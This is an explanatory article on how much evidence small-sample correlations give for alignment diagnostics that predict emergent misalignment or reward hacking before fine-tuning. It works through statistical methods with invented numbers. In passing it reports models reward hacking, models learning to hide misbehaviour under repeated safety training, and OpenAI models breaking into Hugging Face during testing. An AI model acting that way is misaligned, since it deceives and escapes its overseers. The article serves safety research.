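# How much evidence a small-sample correlation gives for an alignment diagnostic

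## What a diagnostic claims and how it is usually tested

An alignment diagnostic is a score computed before a training run to predict how the trained model will behave. The model is usually a language model, and the run is usually fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers fine-tune a model to give it a skill or a style, but the training sometimes has effects they didn't intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. Broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data is called emergent misalignment. A working diagnostic would warn developers of it before they train on the dataset.

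The usual evidence for a diagnostic is a correlation over a small number of points. Researchers take perhaps five to fifteen datasets, prompts, training recipes or models, compute the score for each, train, and report that high scores went with bad behaviour. With so few points, even a correlation of 0.9 may be quite weak evidence, and how weak depends partly on what the researchers want to show with it.

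A "pre-training diagnostic" here is one applied before the training run in question. The term does not refer to "pretraining", the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, which most models that researchers run diagnostics on finished long ago. A pre-training diagnostic can use data from other runs but not from the run itself. For example, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses records of smaller, finished runs to forecast when a run will start reward hacking (earning a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task). Researchers at EleutherAI also tried to predict reward hacking, but they used the first few copies of a model saved during training, so their method is an early-warning monitor and not a diagnostic in this sense.

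### Why predict before training

The alternative is to train the model and audit it afterwards. Apollo Research, a company that tests other developers' models, points out in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that auditing a finished model delays its release. The time for these audits is also shrinking. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The blogger miclchen collected testing windows from developers' release documents in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

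An audit starts only once the misaligned model exists, which is arguably a bigger problem than speed. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two things a developer can do at that point. One is to trace the failure back to the data, filter it and retrain, and the other is to add a round of safety training. Both are slow and expensive. Repeated safety training can also fit the model to the tests that exposed the failure, and may teach it to hide the misbehaviour instead of dropping it. With the strongest models, the audit itself can be dangerous. Axios reported that during safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

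Prediction is also faster than fine-tuning. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) timed both on one processor. For one dataset and a 14-billion-parameter model, the diagnostic took 449 seconds and fine-tuning took 2,519. For a model from another family, the diagnostic took 708 seconds and fine-tuning took 7,371. A developer with thirty candidate datasets could therefore score them all and train on only three.

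Expert judgement does not fill the gap either. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, experts in a pre-registered survey (one whose organisers fix the plan in advance) failed to predict emergent misalignment. Neither human annotators nor a strong language model can pick out anything suspicious in the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, and Chen and colleagues found that leading models do little better than chance when asked directly for a forecast. A diagnostic would therefore be useful to have, which makes it tempting to accept one too early, but these failures have no bearing on whether a given diagnostic works.

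### Cases, outcomes and seeds

A case is one independent point in the validation: a dataset, prompt, recipe or model, together with its diagnostic and its outcome. What counts as a case varies between studies. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on a more coherent list of values hold to it more firmly. Each case was a list of six values that a developer might want a model to hold. The diagnostic was the average similarity between the model's internal activation patterns for the six values, taken over all fifteen pairs. They computed it for 64 lists and then trained a separate copy of one model on each list, which gave 64 cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) uses evaluation questions as cases, because it tries to predict from activations before fine-tuning how well aligned the later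 answers to each question will be. Accurate predictions would help someone who wants to know where a model will misbehave, but would not tell them which of two datasets to avoid.

The outcome is the behaviour that researchers measure after training, such as the share of misaligned answers. It is usually calculated from many individual scores. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, describes a typical procedure. The researchers gave each fine-tuned model eight open-ended prompts and collected 150 answers per prompt, or 1,200 per model. A second language model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 on coherence and below 30 on alignment. One model, fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, gave 918 coherent answers, of which 54 were misaligned, a rate of 5.9%.

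That rate is a group score, meaning an average over many items that stands for one case. The items can be questions, training examples, samples or whole training runs, and the diagnostic is often a group score too. Having 1,200 answers makes the 5.9% more precise for that one model, but the model still counts as one case.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the training examples. Two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds may behave differently. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with several seeds and found emergent misalignment consistently across seeds in only two. Careful researchers therefore train several models per case and average the results, which adds another level of averaging to the group score.

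### The usual procedure, with invented numbers

Most validations go through the same steps:

1. Compute the diagnostic for each candidate, using the model as it stands before the run.
2. Train a model on each candidate, ideally with several seeds.
3. Measure the behaviour of each trained model and average it into one outcome per candidate.
4. Plot the outcomes against the diagnostics, one point per candidate.
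5. Report a correlation.

For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did this with prompts as the candidates, to choose instructions that keep a model from learning an unwanted behavior in training.

The correlation is nearly always Pearson's r or Spearman's ρ. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It is 1 if they all lie on a rising line, −1 if they all lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no straight-line trend. Spearman's ρ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is Pearson's r computed after replacing each value with its rank, so it uses the order of the values but ignores how far apart they are.

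In an invented example, a team's diagnostic gives five fine-tuning datasets, A to E, scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The models fine-tuned on them give misaligned answers at rates of 2%, 4%, 3%, 9% and 10%. The mean score is 3 and the mean rate is 5.6%. The table shows how far each dataset's score and rate are from these means.

| Dataset | Score $x$ | Rate $y$ (%) | $x - 3$ | $y - 5.6$ | Product | Rank of $x$ | Rank of $y$ |
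|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −1 | −1.6 | 1.6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | −2.6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 5 | 5 |

The products add up to 21. A product is positive when a dataset is above both means or below both, so a large sum means that score and rate move together. To put the sum on a scale from −1 to 1, divide it by the spread of the two columns. The squared deviations of the scores add up to 10 and those of the rates to 53.2, so

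$$r = \frac{21}{\sqrt{10 \times 53.2}} = \frac{21}{23.07} = 0.91.$$

For Spearman's ρ only the ranks matter. They agree for A, D and E and differ by one place for B and for C. The squared differences $d^2$ add up to 2, and with $n = 5$ cases and no ties the standard shortcut gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.90.$$

### Four claims from one plot

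A paper with this plot in it could go on to make any of four claims:

1. Association: in these cases, the score and the outcome went together.
2. Ranking: the score puts new cases in the right order.
3. Size: the score gives the outcome of a new case to within a useful margin.
4. Intervention: changing the score changes the outcome.

The plot alone supports only the association, because it includes no new dataset and nobody in the example altered a dataset to see what would happen.

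In a title, "predicts" may mean only "is associated with", since statisticians use the word for any variable that goes along with another. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studies models in which a special training prompt has suppressed a bad behaviour. Prompts that bring the behaviour back also tend to put the model into an internal state close to the one from training. The paper calls these results correlational and leaves open whether the similarity helps bring the behaviour back.

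A developer choosing between two datasets needs a diagnostic that ranks them correctly. In the invented example, the score orders nine of the ten pairs correctly, reversing only B and C. But the team already had those datasets, and the choice is between new ones, F and G. Evidence for ranking has to come from cases not used to build the diagnostic. Deng and colleagues have some evidence of this kind, a rank correlation of 0.85 over eight training recipes that they kept out of the fitting.

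Size matters as soon as there is a threshold, and a correlation is a poor guide to it. Multiply all five rates by ten, to 20, 40, 30, 90 and 100%, and r is still 0.91. To predict a size one needs the line itself. The best-fitting line through the original five points is

$$\text{rate} = 2.1 \times \text{score} - 0.7,$$

which gives 5.6% for dataset C. The actual rate was 3%. A team that rejects every dataset with a predicted rate above 5% would have thrown C out for nothing, and C is one of the points that the team used to draw the line.

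Published results show how much a diagnostic's accuracy in ranking effects can differ from its accuracy in predicting their size. Wang and colleagues studied innocent-looking datasets that shift a model's favourite animal, leader or place. Their diagnostic averages the model's internal activations over the dataset and adds that average to the activations of the model, before any training on the dataset, while it answers test questions. It then counts how often the answer names the target. The rates for one model were as follows.

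| Target | Untrained (%) | Predicted (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | +12.4 | +16.6 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | +7.2 | −72.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | +12.6 | +89.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | +7.6 | +5.8 |

The predictions for the panda and the United Kingdom are close. The prediction for Reagan has the right direction but is far off in size, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. Spearman's ρ for the four changes is still 1, because their predicted order matches their actual order exactly. If the final rates are ranked instead, ρ is −0.4. Neither value deserves much weight with only four cases, but a reader who saw only "ρ = 1" would not know that the New York prediction had the wrong direction.

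A developer who cleans a dataset until its score looks safe is relying on intervention. Suppose that the invented diagnostic reacts to crude language, and that the cruder datasets among A to E also happen to contain more harmful advice. The correlation of 0.91 is then real. But if the team removes the swear words from dataset E, the score drops while the harmful advice remains, and presumably most of the 10% does too.

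To test this claim, researchers have to set the score themselves before training a model. For example, *DataShield* (2026) scored the examples in two ordinary instruction datasets for their tendency to weaken a model's safety training, then fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples and, separately, on the 1,000 lowest. The high-scoring examples left models more open to harmful requests than examples picked by rival scoring methods did. This is better evidence than a scatter plot because the experimenters decided which model got which score. However, it does not fully isolate the property the score is meant to measure, since high-scoring examples may differ from low-scoring ones in other ways.

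Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, removed that doubt by introducing the cause themselves. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the training prompts to show a trait such as overconfidence, checked that the trained model picked it up, and then trained again while counteracting that trait specifically. The trait mostly receded, though deleting the words that expressed the trait worked less reliably for diffuse traits than the other methods.

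A diagnostic that forecasts well is not guaranteed to work for filtering training data. Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that does well above chance on new models and new datasets, then used its signals to delete suspect examples from a real training corpus. On multiple-choice tests, the filtered data added the least misalignment in all four models, with a tie in one, but the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In long simulated conversations with one of the models, filtering reduced the added misalignment from 0.13 to 0.09 on the audit's scale, a difference within the margin of error.

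## Counting the cases and putting an interval on the correlation

The number of independent cases, n, mainly determines how well a small plot supports even a claim of association. If a diagnostic has one value per dataset, n is the number of datasets, no matter how many questions, samples or seeds went into each average. In the running example with datasets A to E, n is 5.

### One thousand answers, five cases

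Suppose the team asked each of its five models 200 questions. The results file has 1,000 rows, each with a dataset's score and one answer, marked as misaligned or not. The models gave 4, 8, 6, 18 and 20 misaligned answers. An analyst who correlates the two columns gets r = 0.13, because single answers are much noisier than averages, and a p-value of about 0.00004. (A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the true correlation were zero.) An analyst who first copies each dataset's average rate onto all 200 of its rows gets the familiar r = 0.91, but the software then uses n = 1,000 and gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.90 to 0.92, whereas the interval with n = 5 is 0.14 to 0.99.

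Copying the averages is a mistake because it turns one measurement into 200. Correlating single answers assumes that any two datasets with the same score produce models with the same underlying rate of misaligned answers, so that the questions are the only source of random variation. The validation is meant to test whether datasets with similar scores behave alike, so it can't assume this. All 200 rows for dataset D have a score of 4. Another 200 questions would measure D's 9% more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether a different dataset with a score of 4 also leads to 9%.

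Biologists call this error pseudoreplication. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give the example of a researcher who tests whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice by weighing the brains of one male and one female five times each. This gives ten measurements but only one mouse of each sex. They also checked 200 animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. The researchers made this error in 46% of the studies and counted correctly in 22%. The rest gave too little information to tell.

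Lazic and colleagues recommend distinguishing what a study measures, what it assigns to a treatment and what it draws conclusions about. When researchers validate a diagnostic, they measure answers and train models, but they usually want to draw conclusions about datasets. Training with ten seeds on each of five datasets produces 50 models but still covers only five datasets. Similarly, to compare outbred and inbred mice, it is not enough to test many mice from one strain of each kind, because the two strains may differ for reasons unrelated to inbreeding.

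The right number of cases depends on the conclusion. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a reply to Lazic and colleagues, notes that treating repeated measurements of one mouse as independent can produce false positives when the conclusion extends beyond that mouse. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that repeated answers from one language model support conclusions about that model with those settings, but not about language models in general. It can therefore be correct to count questions as cases if the claim is about new questions for the same model. Liu and colleagues tested 64 value lists on copies of one model, which gives 64 cases for a claim about value lists but only one for a claim about models.

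Statisticians have formulas for data that come in groups. The design effect, due to Leslie Kish, is the factor by which grouping shrinks the effective number of observations:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + c\,(m - 1),$$

where $m$ is the number of observations per group and $c$ is the correlation between two observations from the same group. With 200 answers per dataset and $c = 0.1$, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 answers are worth about 48 independent ones. With $c = 1$ the factor is 200 and they are worth five. Grouping can matter a lot even when $c$ is small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, allowed for the fact that many questions in a reading test share a passage, and the standard error of a model's score tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

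Such formulas don't help a study with five datasets, because five groups are too few to estimate $c$. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) say in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, that the usual corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 models as the groups, they warn, a test meant to give 5% false positives gives 8% to 12%. It is safer to average each dataset's answers into one number and use n = 5.

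### Cases that resemble each other

Even n = 5 may overstate the number of independent cases. The formulas below assume independence, which means that knowing how far one case lies from the general trend doesn't help you predict how far the others lie from it. Models from one family often violate this assumption because they share training data, design and sometimes weights. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared the wrong answers of 37 language models on a multiple-choice test with over 12,000 questions. When two models missed the same question, they tended to pick the same wrong option much more often than chance would explain, and the models fell into clusters.

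The dependence is easier to see among models fine-tuned from the same base. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the same architecture. Six were base models trained from scratch, and the others were fine-tuned from those six. The paper treats any two models with the same base as dependent. Validating a diagnostic on all 21 would give 21 points on a plot but perhaps only six separate pieces of evidence.

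Counting similar models as separate cases can make the interval much narrower. Suppose ten models consist of five nearly identical pairs, and r is 0.9. The 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.98 if n is 10, and 0.09 to 0.99 if n is 5. The right interval lies somewhere between these, depending on how alike the pairs are, but the plot looks the same whichever n is used.

Datasets can be related too. Suppose that A, B and C in the running example come from one textbook publisher, and D and E from one web forum. The forum datasets have higher scores and worse outcomes, but they probably also have shorter sentences and more spelling mistakes, and a count of spelling mistakes might have "predicted" the outcomes just as well. The study has closer to two independent cases than five, and any two points lie exactly on a line. Among the three textbook datasets alone, r is 0.5. A reader should check where the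 cases came from before doing any arithmetic, and researchers with related cases should at least report r after averaging each family or source into a single point.

### Fisher's interval

Once n is settled, a confidence interval gives the range of true correlations compatible with the observed one. The true correlation is the one researchers would find if they tested every dataset of the kind they sampled from. The method used to compute a 95% confidence interval produces intervals that contain the true correlation in 95% of repeated studies.

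The obvious recipe, r plus or minus a margin, works badly near the ends of the scale. If the true correlation is 0.9, an estimate can be too high by at most 0.1 but too low by much more. Ronald Fisher's solution was to stretch the scale so that the errors become roughly symmetric, build the interval there, and convert it back:

1. Compute $z = \operatorname{atanh}(r) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$.
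2. Take $z \pm 1.96 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$. The fraction is the standard error of z, meaning its typical error from sample to sample.
3. Convert both ends back to correlations with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which undoes the first step.

In the running example r is 0.9105, so

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.9105}{0.0895} = 1.530, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{5-3}} = 0.707.$$

The margin is 1.96 × 0.707 = 1.386, which gives limits of 0.144 and 2.916 on the stretched scale. Taking hyperbolic tangents converts these to correlations of 0.14 and 0.99. The data are compatible with a nearly perfect diagnostic, but also with one that accounts for about 2% of the variance in outcomes (0.14 squared) and would be useless for choosing between datasets.

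The table shows the same calculation for two observed correlations and several values of n.

| Cases (n) | Interval for r = 0.9 | Interval for r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.45 to 1.00 | −0.85 to 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 | −0.41 to 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 15 | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0.13 to 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.21 to 0.82 |

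For r = 0.9, the upper end of the interval barely moves between 4 and 20 cases, while the lower end rises from −0.45 to 0.76. More cases therefore mostly help to rule out a weak diagnostic. The lower end rises fastest when there are few cases, from 0.09 to 0.53 between five and eight cases, but only from 0.62 to 0.76 between ten and twenty. With three cases the standard error is 1 divided by zero, so there is no interval. An r of 0.6, which many people would call promising, is compatible with no correlation even at ten cases.

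Some programs subtract a small correction from Fisher's z because it tends to come out slightly too high. SAS offers this as an option, according to its manual, *The CORR Procedure*. In the running example, the correction lowers z by 0.11 and changes the interval to 0.03 to 0.99. Humphreys, Puth and colleagues (2018), in *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic*, tested such corrections in simulations and advise against them because none improved the intervals consistently. With or without the correction, the lower end is close enough to zero that its second decimal shouldn't carry much weight.

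The interval gives a range for the correlation, not for the result on the next dataset. A range for one new model's misalignment rate is a prediction interval, which needs a separate calculation.

### What five points cannot check

Fisher's interval is accurate when the scores and outcomes are roughly normal as a pair, meaning that their points form an elliptical cloud around a straight line, with no outliers. When Humphreys and colleagues drew samples of ten from such a cloud, the 95% interval contained the true correlation 94.8% to 96.4% of the time, depending on how strong that correlation was. They did not test samples of five, but the shape of the data is probably a bigger problem than the formula. Misalignment rates can't go below zero and may bunch there, and many low outcomes with a few high ones would not form an elliptical cloud.

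Neither a plot nor a formal test can establish whether five points come from a normal distribution, because normal samples that small often look irregular and badly skewed ones may look fine. With a hundred cases, a researcher could see a departure from normality in a plot.

An invented example shows how misleading the interval can be. Four datasets have scores of 1 or 2 and rates of 1% or 2%, in all four combinations, so their correlation is exactly 0. A fifth has a score of 10 and a rate of 10%. Over all five, r is 0.98, with a Fisher interval from 0.76 to 1.00, while Spearman's ρ is only 0.56. The high r depends on the fifth dataset, which is extreme in both score and rate, so the interval makes the evidence for the diagnostic look stronger than it is.

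The quickest check for this is to leave out one case at a time and recompute r. In the example just given, r falls from 0.98 to 0 when the extreme dataset is removed. No single dataset is responsible for the correlation in the running example, where r is 0.88 without A, 0.91 without B, 0.99 without C, 0.91 without D and 0.83 without E.

The five values are bound to be similar because any two of the subsets share three of their four cases, so the range 0.83 to 0.99 shouldn't be read as a margin of error. Each value is also less certain than the original r, because it uses only four cases. Without E, for example, Fisher's interval is −0.65 to 1.00. Leaving cases out can reveal that a result depends on one point, but it can't show what five other datasets would have given.

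The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without assuming normal data. It draws n cases at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and computes r for the draw. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. With five cases there are only 126 different sets to draw, few enough to compute the interval exactly. Nearly 10% of the draws contain just two different cases, and two points give an r of exactly 1 or −1. For the running example the interval is 0.40 to 1.00. This is narrower than Fisher's, although it comes from the same five points and fewer assumptions. It also includes a perfect correlation, which is impossible here because the observed points don't lie on a line.

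Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, notes that people use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, which he calls "backward". The simple bootstrap interval is too narrow in small samples. For the mean of five normal values, he calculates that an interval of that width would miss the true mean on each side 7.7% of the time instead of 2.5%. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, since they all come from the same five cases.

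The bootstrap becomes more useful as n grows. In simulations by Humphreys and colleagues, intervals from a refined version contained the true value in 92.0% to 95.8% of samples of ten. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* describes a sample of 17 points with an outlier and r = 0.49. Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.79, which just excludes zero, while the bootstrap gave −0.19 to 0.87. The disagreement was a sign that the data did not suit the formula. At n = 5, a disagreement could equally well arise because the bootstrap itself is unreliable.

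### Testing for any correlation at all

Many papers report a p-value instead of an interval. For Pearson's r the standard choice is a t-test, which converts the correlation to

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = 0.9105 \times \sqrt{\frac{3}{0.171}} = 3.81.$$

With n − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is 0.032. "Two-sided" means that a strong negative correlation would also have counted as a finding. The result is significant by the usual convention of p < 0.05.

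A permutation test does not assume a normal distribution. If the diagnostic were unrelated to the outcomes, every pairing of the five rates with the five scores would be equally likely. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 pairings, so one can list them all and count how many give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one, which is 0.90 for Spearman's ρ. The pairing that puts all the ranks in perfect order and the four that swap a single pair of neighbours are the only ones with ρ of 0.90 or higher. Another five give −0.90 or lower, so the two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. Lane's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* works through an example with the same n and ρ and reaches the same conclusion. The correlation is significant at the 0.05 level only if the researcher predicted its direction in advance (5/120 = 0.042).

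One can also shuffle the actual rates instead of their ranks. Eight of the 120 pairings then give an r at least as far from zero as 0.91, so p is 0.067. For the same five points, the t-test gave 0.032 and shuffling the ranks gave 0.083. The t-test gives the lowest p-value because it adds an assumption about the shape of the data, which five points are too few to check. A team that tried all three and reported only the t-test would be choosing its test after seeing the data, which is a separate problem.

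A small sample also limits how low the permutation p-value can go. Two rankings of four cases can be paired in 24 ways. A perfect match and a perfect reversal are equally extreme, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. A diagnostic that ranks four datasets perfectly therefore can't reach 0.05 on a two-sided test. The table gives the minimum p-value for several values of n, with the ρ that a study needs for p below 0.05. The required ρ values come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*.

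| Cases (n) | Smallest possible two-sided p | ρ needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.083 | impossible |
| 5 | 0.017 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.886 |
| 8 | 0.00005 | 0.738 |
| 10 | below 0.000001 | 0.648 |

A finding can be wrong even when its p-value is the smallest the test allows. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared ways of training image-recognition networks, with five seeds each. A permutation test on five paired seeds has 2⁵ = 32 possible outcomes, so its smallest one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. The main comparisons reached that value because all five seeds agreed. Leutenegger later found that a programming error had left part of the network in the wrong mode during measurement for two of the training methods, and the central finding reversed once the error was fixed. The seeds had agreed because they all shared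 the error, which is why five seeds are not five independent checks of a result.

A high p-value is only weak evidence that a diagnostic doesn't work. In simulations by Humphreys and colleagues with ten cases and a true correlation of 0.5, the t-test reached significance in only 32% of samples, so a diagnostic of moderate quality would usually fail the test. With five cases, r has to be at least 0.88 to be significant, so any significant correlation a five-case study reports will be very high, even if the true correlation is modest.

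### The evidence as a ratio

A Bayes factor measures the evidence for a correlation more directly than a p-value does. It is the probability of the data if there is some correlation, divided by the probability of the same data if there is none. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times more likely if there is a correlation. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the odds in favour of a correlation are about 30 to 1, although it is easy to misread it that way.

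"None" means a correlation of exactly zero, but "some correlation" covers every other value between −1 and 1. Calculating a probability under "some correlation" therefore requires a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each value is before seeing the data. A convenient choice is a normal distribution centred on zero on Fisher's stretched scale, with a standard deviation τ. If τ is 0.5, half of the true correlations lie within ±0.33 and 95% within ±0.75. If τ is 1, half lie within ±0.59 and 95% within ±0.96. The smaller τ suits someone who expects most diagnostics to be weak, and the larger suits someone who thinks strong ones are common.

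Write $s^2 = 1/(n-3)$ for the squared standard error. If there is no correlation, z follows a normal distribution with variance $s^2$. If there is some, its variance is $s^2 + \tau^2$, because the true value varies too. Dividing the two densities at the observed z gives

$$\text{BF} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}}\;\exp\!\left[\frac{z^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s^2}-\frac{1}{s^2+\tau^2}\right)\right].$$

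In the running example, $s^2$ is 0.5 and $z^2/2$ is 1.171. With τ = 1, the square root is 0.577 and the exponential is $e^{1.171 \times 1.333} = 4.76$, so their product is 2.75. The table includes other choices of τ.

| What "some correlation" means | Ratio in favour of it |
|---|---|
| Normal prior, τ = 0.5 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Normal prior, τ = 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| All correlations from −1 to 1 equally likely | 2.5 to 1 |
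| Normal prior, τ = 1, positive correlations only | 5.3 to 1 |
| True correlation exactly 0.91 | 10.4 to 1 |

The last row gives the upper limit, because no alternative can fit the data better than one that sets the true correlation equal to the estimate. Nobody could have proposed that value before seeing the data. On this approximation, a result with p = 0.03 can favour a correlation by at most 10.4 to 1, and under the ordinary two-sided priors the ratio is 2 or 3 to 1. A team that committed to a positive correlation beforehand can claim about twice the two-sided ratio, because it gave up the chance to count a negative correlation as a success.

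These figures are approximate because the stretched scale is only roughly normal at n = 5. For the prior that treats all correlations as equally likely, an exact calculation for normal data gives about 3 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1. *A tutorial on Bayesian hypothesis testing of correlation coefficients* (Mulder, Pfadt and Wagenmakers, 2025) recommends this prior, which goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, as a default. The tutorial says an earlier default, from *A default Bayesian hypothesis test for correlations and partial correlations* (Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2012), puts too much weight on correlations near −1 and 1.

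Too wide a prior can reverse the result. With τ = 10, the data in the running example favour "none" by about 1.4 to 1, because the prior puts almost all its weight on correlations practically equal to 1 or −1, which don't fit the data. No normal prior centred on zero gives a ratio above 2.9 in favour of a correlation.

The main argument for Bayes factors is that they can also support the absence of a correlation, which a p-value can't. Five cases can give only weak evidence of absence, though. Even if the five datasets had given an r of exactly 0, the data would have favoured no correlation by only 1.7 to 1 with τ = 1, and by 1.2 to 1 with τ = 0.5. Wetzels and Wagenmakers add that researchers can monitor the Bayes factor as the data come in. That would suit this field, where each new case requires a training run and a team may want to add a sixth dataset only if the first five are inconclusive.

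The main argument against Bayesian methods is that the result depends on the prior. Statisticians have proposed several priors, so a researcher who wants a bigger number can look for one that gives it. *Analytic Posteriors for Pearson's Correlation Coefficient* (2015) works out the mathematics for a class of priors that includes recommendations from five different sets of authors. Default priors may also be too lenient in small samples. In simulations with ten cases, *A simple consistent Bayes factor for testing the Kendall rank correlation coefficient* (2021) found that an existing default test for a related rank correlation declared a correlation far more often than the nominal 5% would allow.

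The objection is a good reason not to publish a single Bayes factor, but not a reason to go back to the p-value alone. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) plots the evidence against a range of assumed effect sizes, so readers can look up the evidence at the size they consider plausible. For a five-case study, reporting Bayes factors under two priors, along with the ceiling, gives readers nearly the same information. In the running example, the evidence is weak under every reasonable prior, so the dispute over priors hardly matters.

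How weak this evidence is depends on what one believed before seeing it. If one in five proposed diagnostics has any real correlation with its outcome, the prior odds are 1 to 4. A ratio of 2.8 then raises the probability of a real correlation from 20% to 41%, and even the maximum ratio of 10.4 raises it only to 72%. A true correlation as small as 0.1 would count as real here.

The ratio grows quickly with more cases. An r of 0.9 over ten cases favours a correlation by about 75 to 1 with τ = 0.5 and about 270 to 1 with τ = 1, provided the ten cases are really independent.

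## What averaging into groups does to a correlation

In the running example, the same data gave r = 0.13 across the 1,000 single answers and r = 0.91 across the five dataset averages. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A correlation between group averages, which statisticians call an ecological correlation, can be much higher than the correlation among the items inside the groups, and can even have the opposite sign. Validations of diagnostics nearly always use averages, so a reader needs to know how the averaging affected the correlation.

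### Robinson's census figures

The best-known demonstration is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used data on 97 million people aged ten and over from the 1930 US census. About 16% of the black population was illiterate, compared with 2.7% of the white population. Across individuals, the correlation between being black and being illiterate, both treated as yes-or-no variables, was 0.203. Robinson then correlated the percentage of residents who were black with the percentage who were illiterate, across the states and across the Census Bureau's nine regions. He did the same for foreign birth and illiteracy.

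| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For foreign birth, the sign of the correlation reverses. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the US (9.9% against 3.1%), but states with many immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants tended to settle where the native population was more literate. The reversal remains after correcting errors in Robinson's state data, which changes the state correlation from −0.526 to −0.46.

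Many different individual correlations are compatible with the same ecological correlation, because the ecological correlation uses only each region's totals. In the census tables, New England had 6.7 million people, of whom 76,000 were black and 244,000 were illiterate. These totals would be the same if all 76,000 black residents had been illiterate, or none of them. The census counted about 4,000 illiterate black residents.

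The warning predates Robinson's work. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes an article in which Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer trace it to E. L. Thorndike in 1939. Hubert and Wainer add that ecological correlations, which are computed from group averages, tend to be much higher than individual ones.

### Splitting a correlation in two

Robinson printed a formula that connects the two levels, but he had no space for the derivation and offered to mail it to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. It is fairly short. Take item $i$ in group $g$, with a value $x_{gi}$. Its distance from the overall mean has two parts, the distance of its group from the overall mean and its own distance from its group:

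$$x_{gi} - \bar{x} = (\bar{x}_g - \bar{x}) + (x_{gi} - \bar{x}_g).$$

The same holds for $y$. To get the correlation, multiply the two expressions and add up over all items. This gives four sums, but two of them mix a group's distance with an item's distance, and these are zero because the items' distances from their own group mean cancel out. What remains is

$$S_{xy} = B_{xy} + W_{xy},$$

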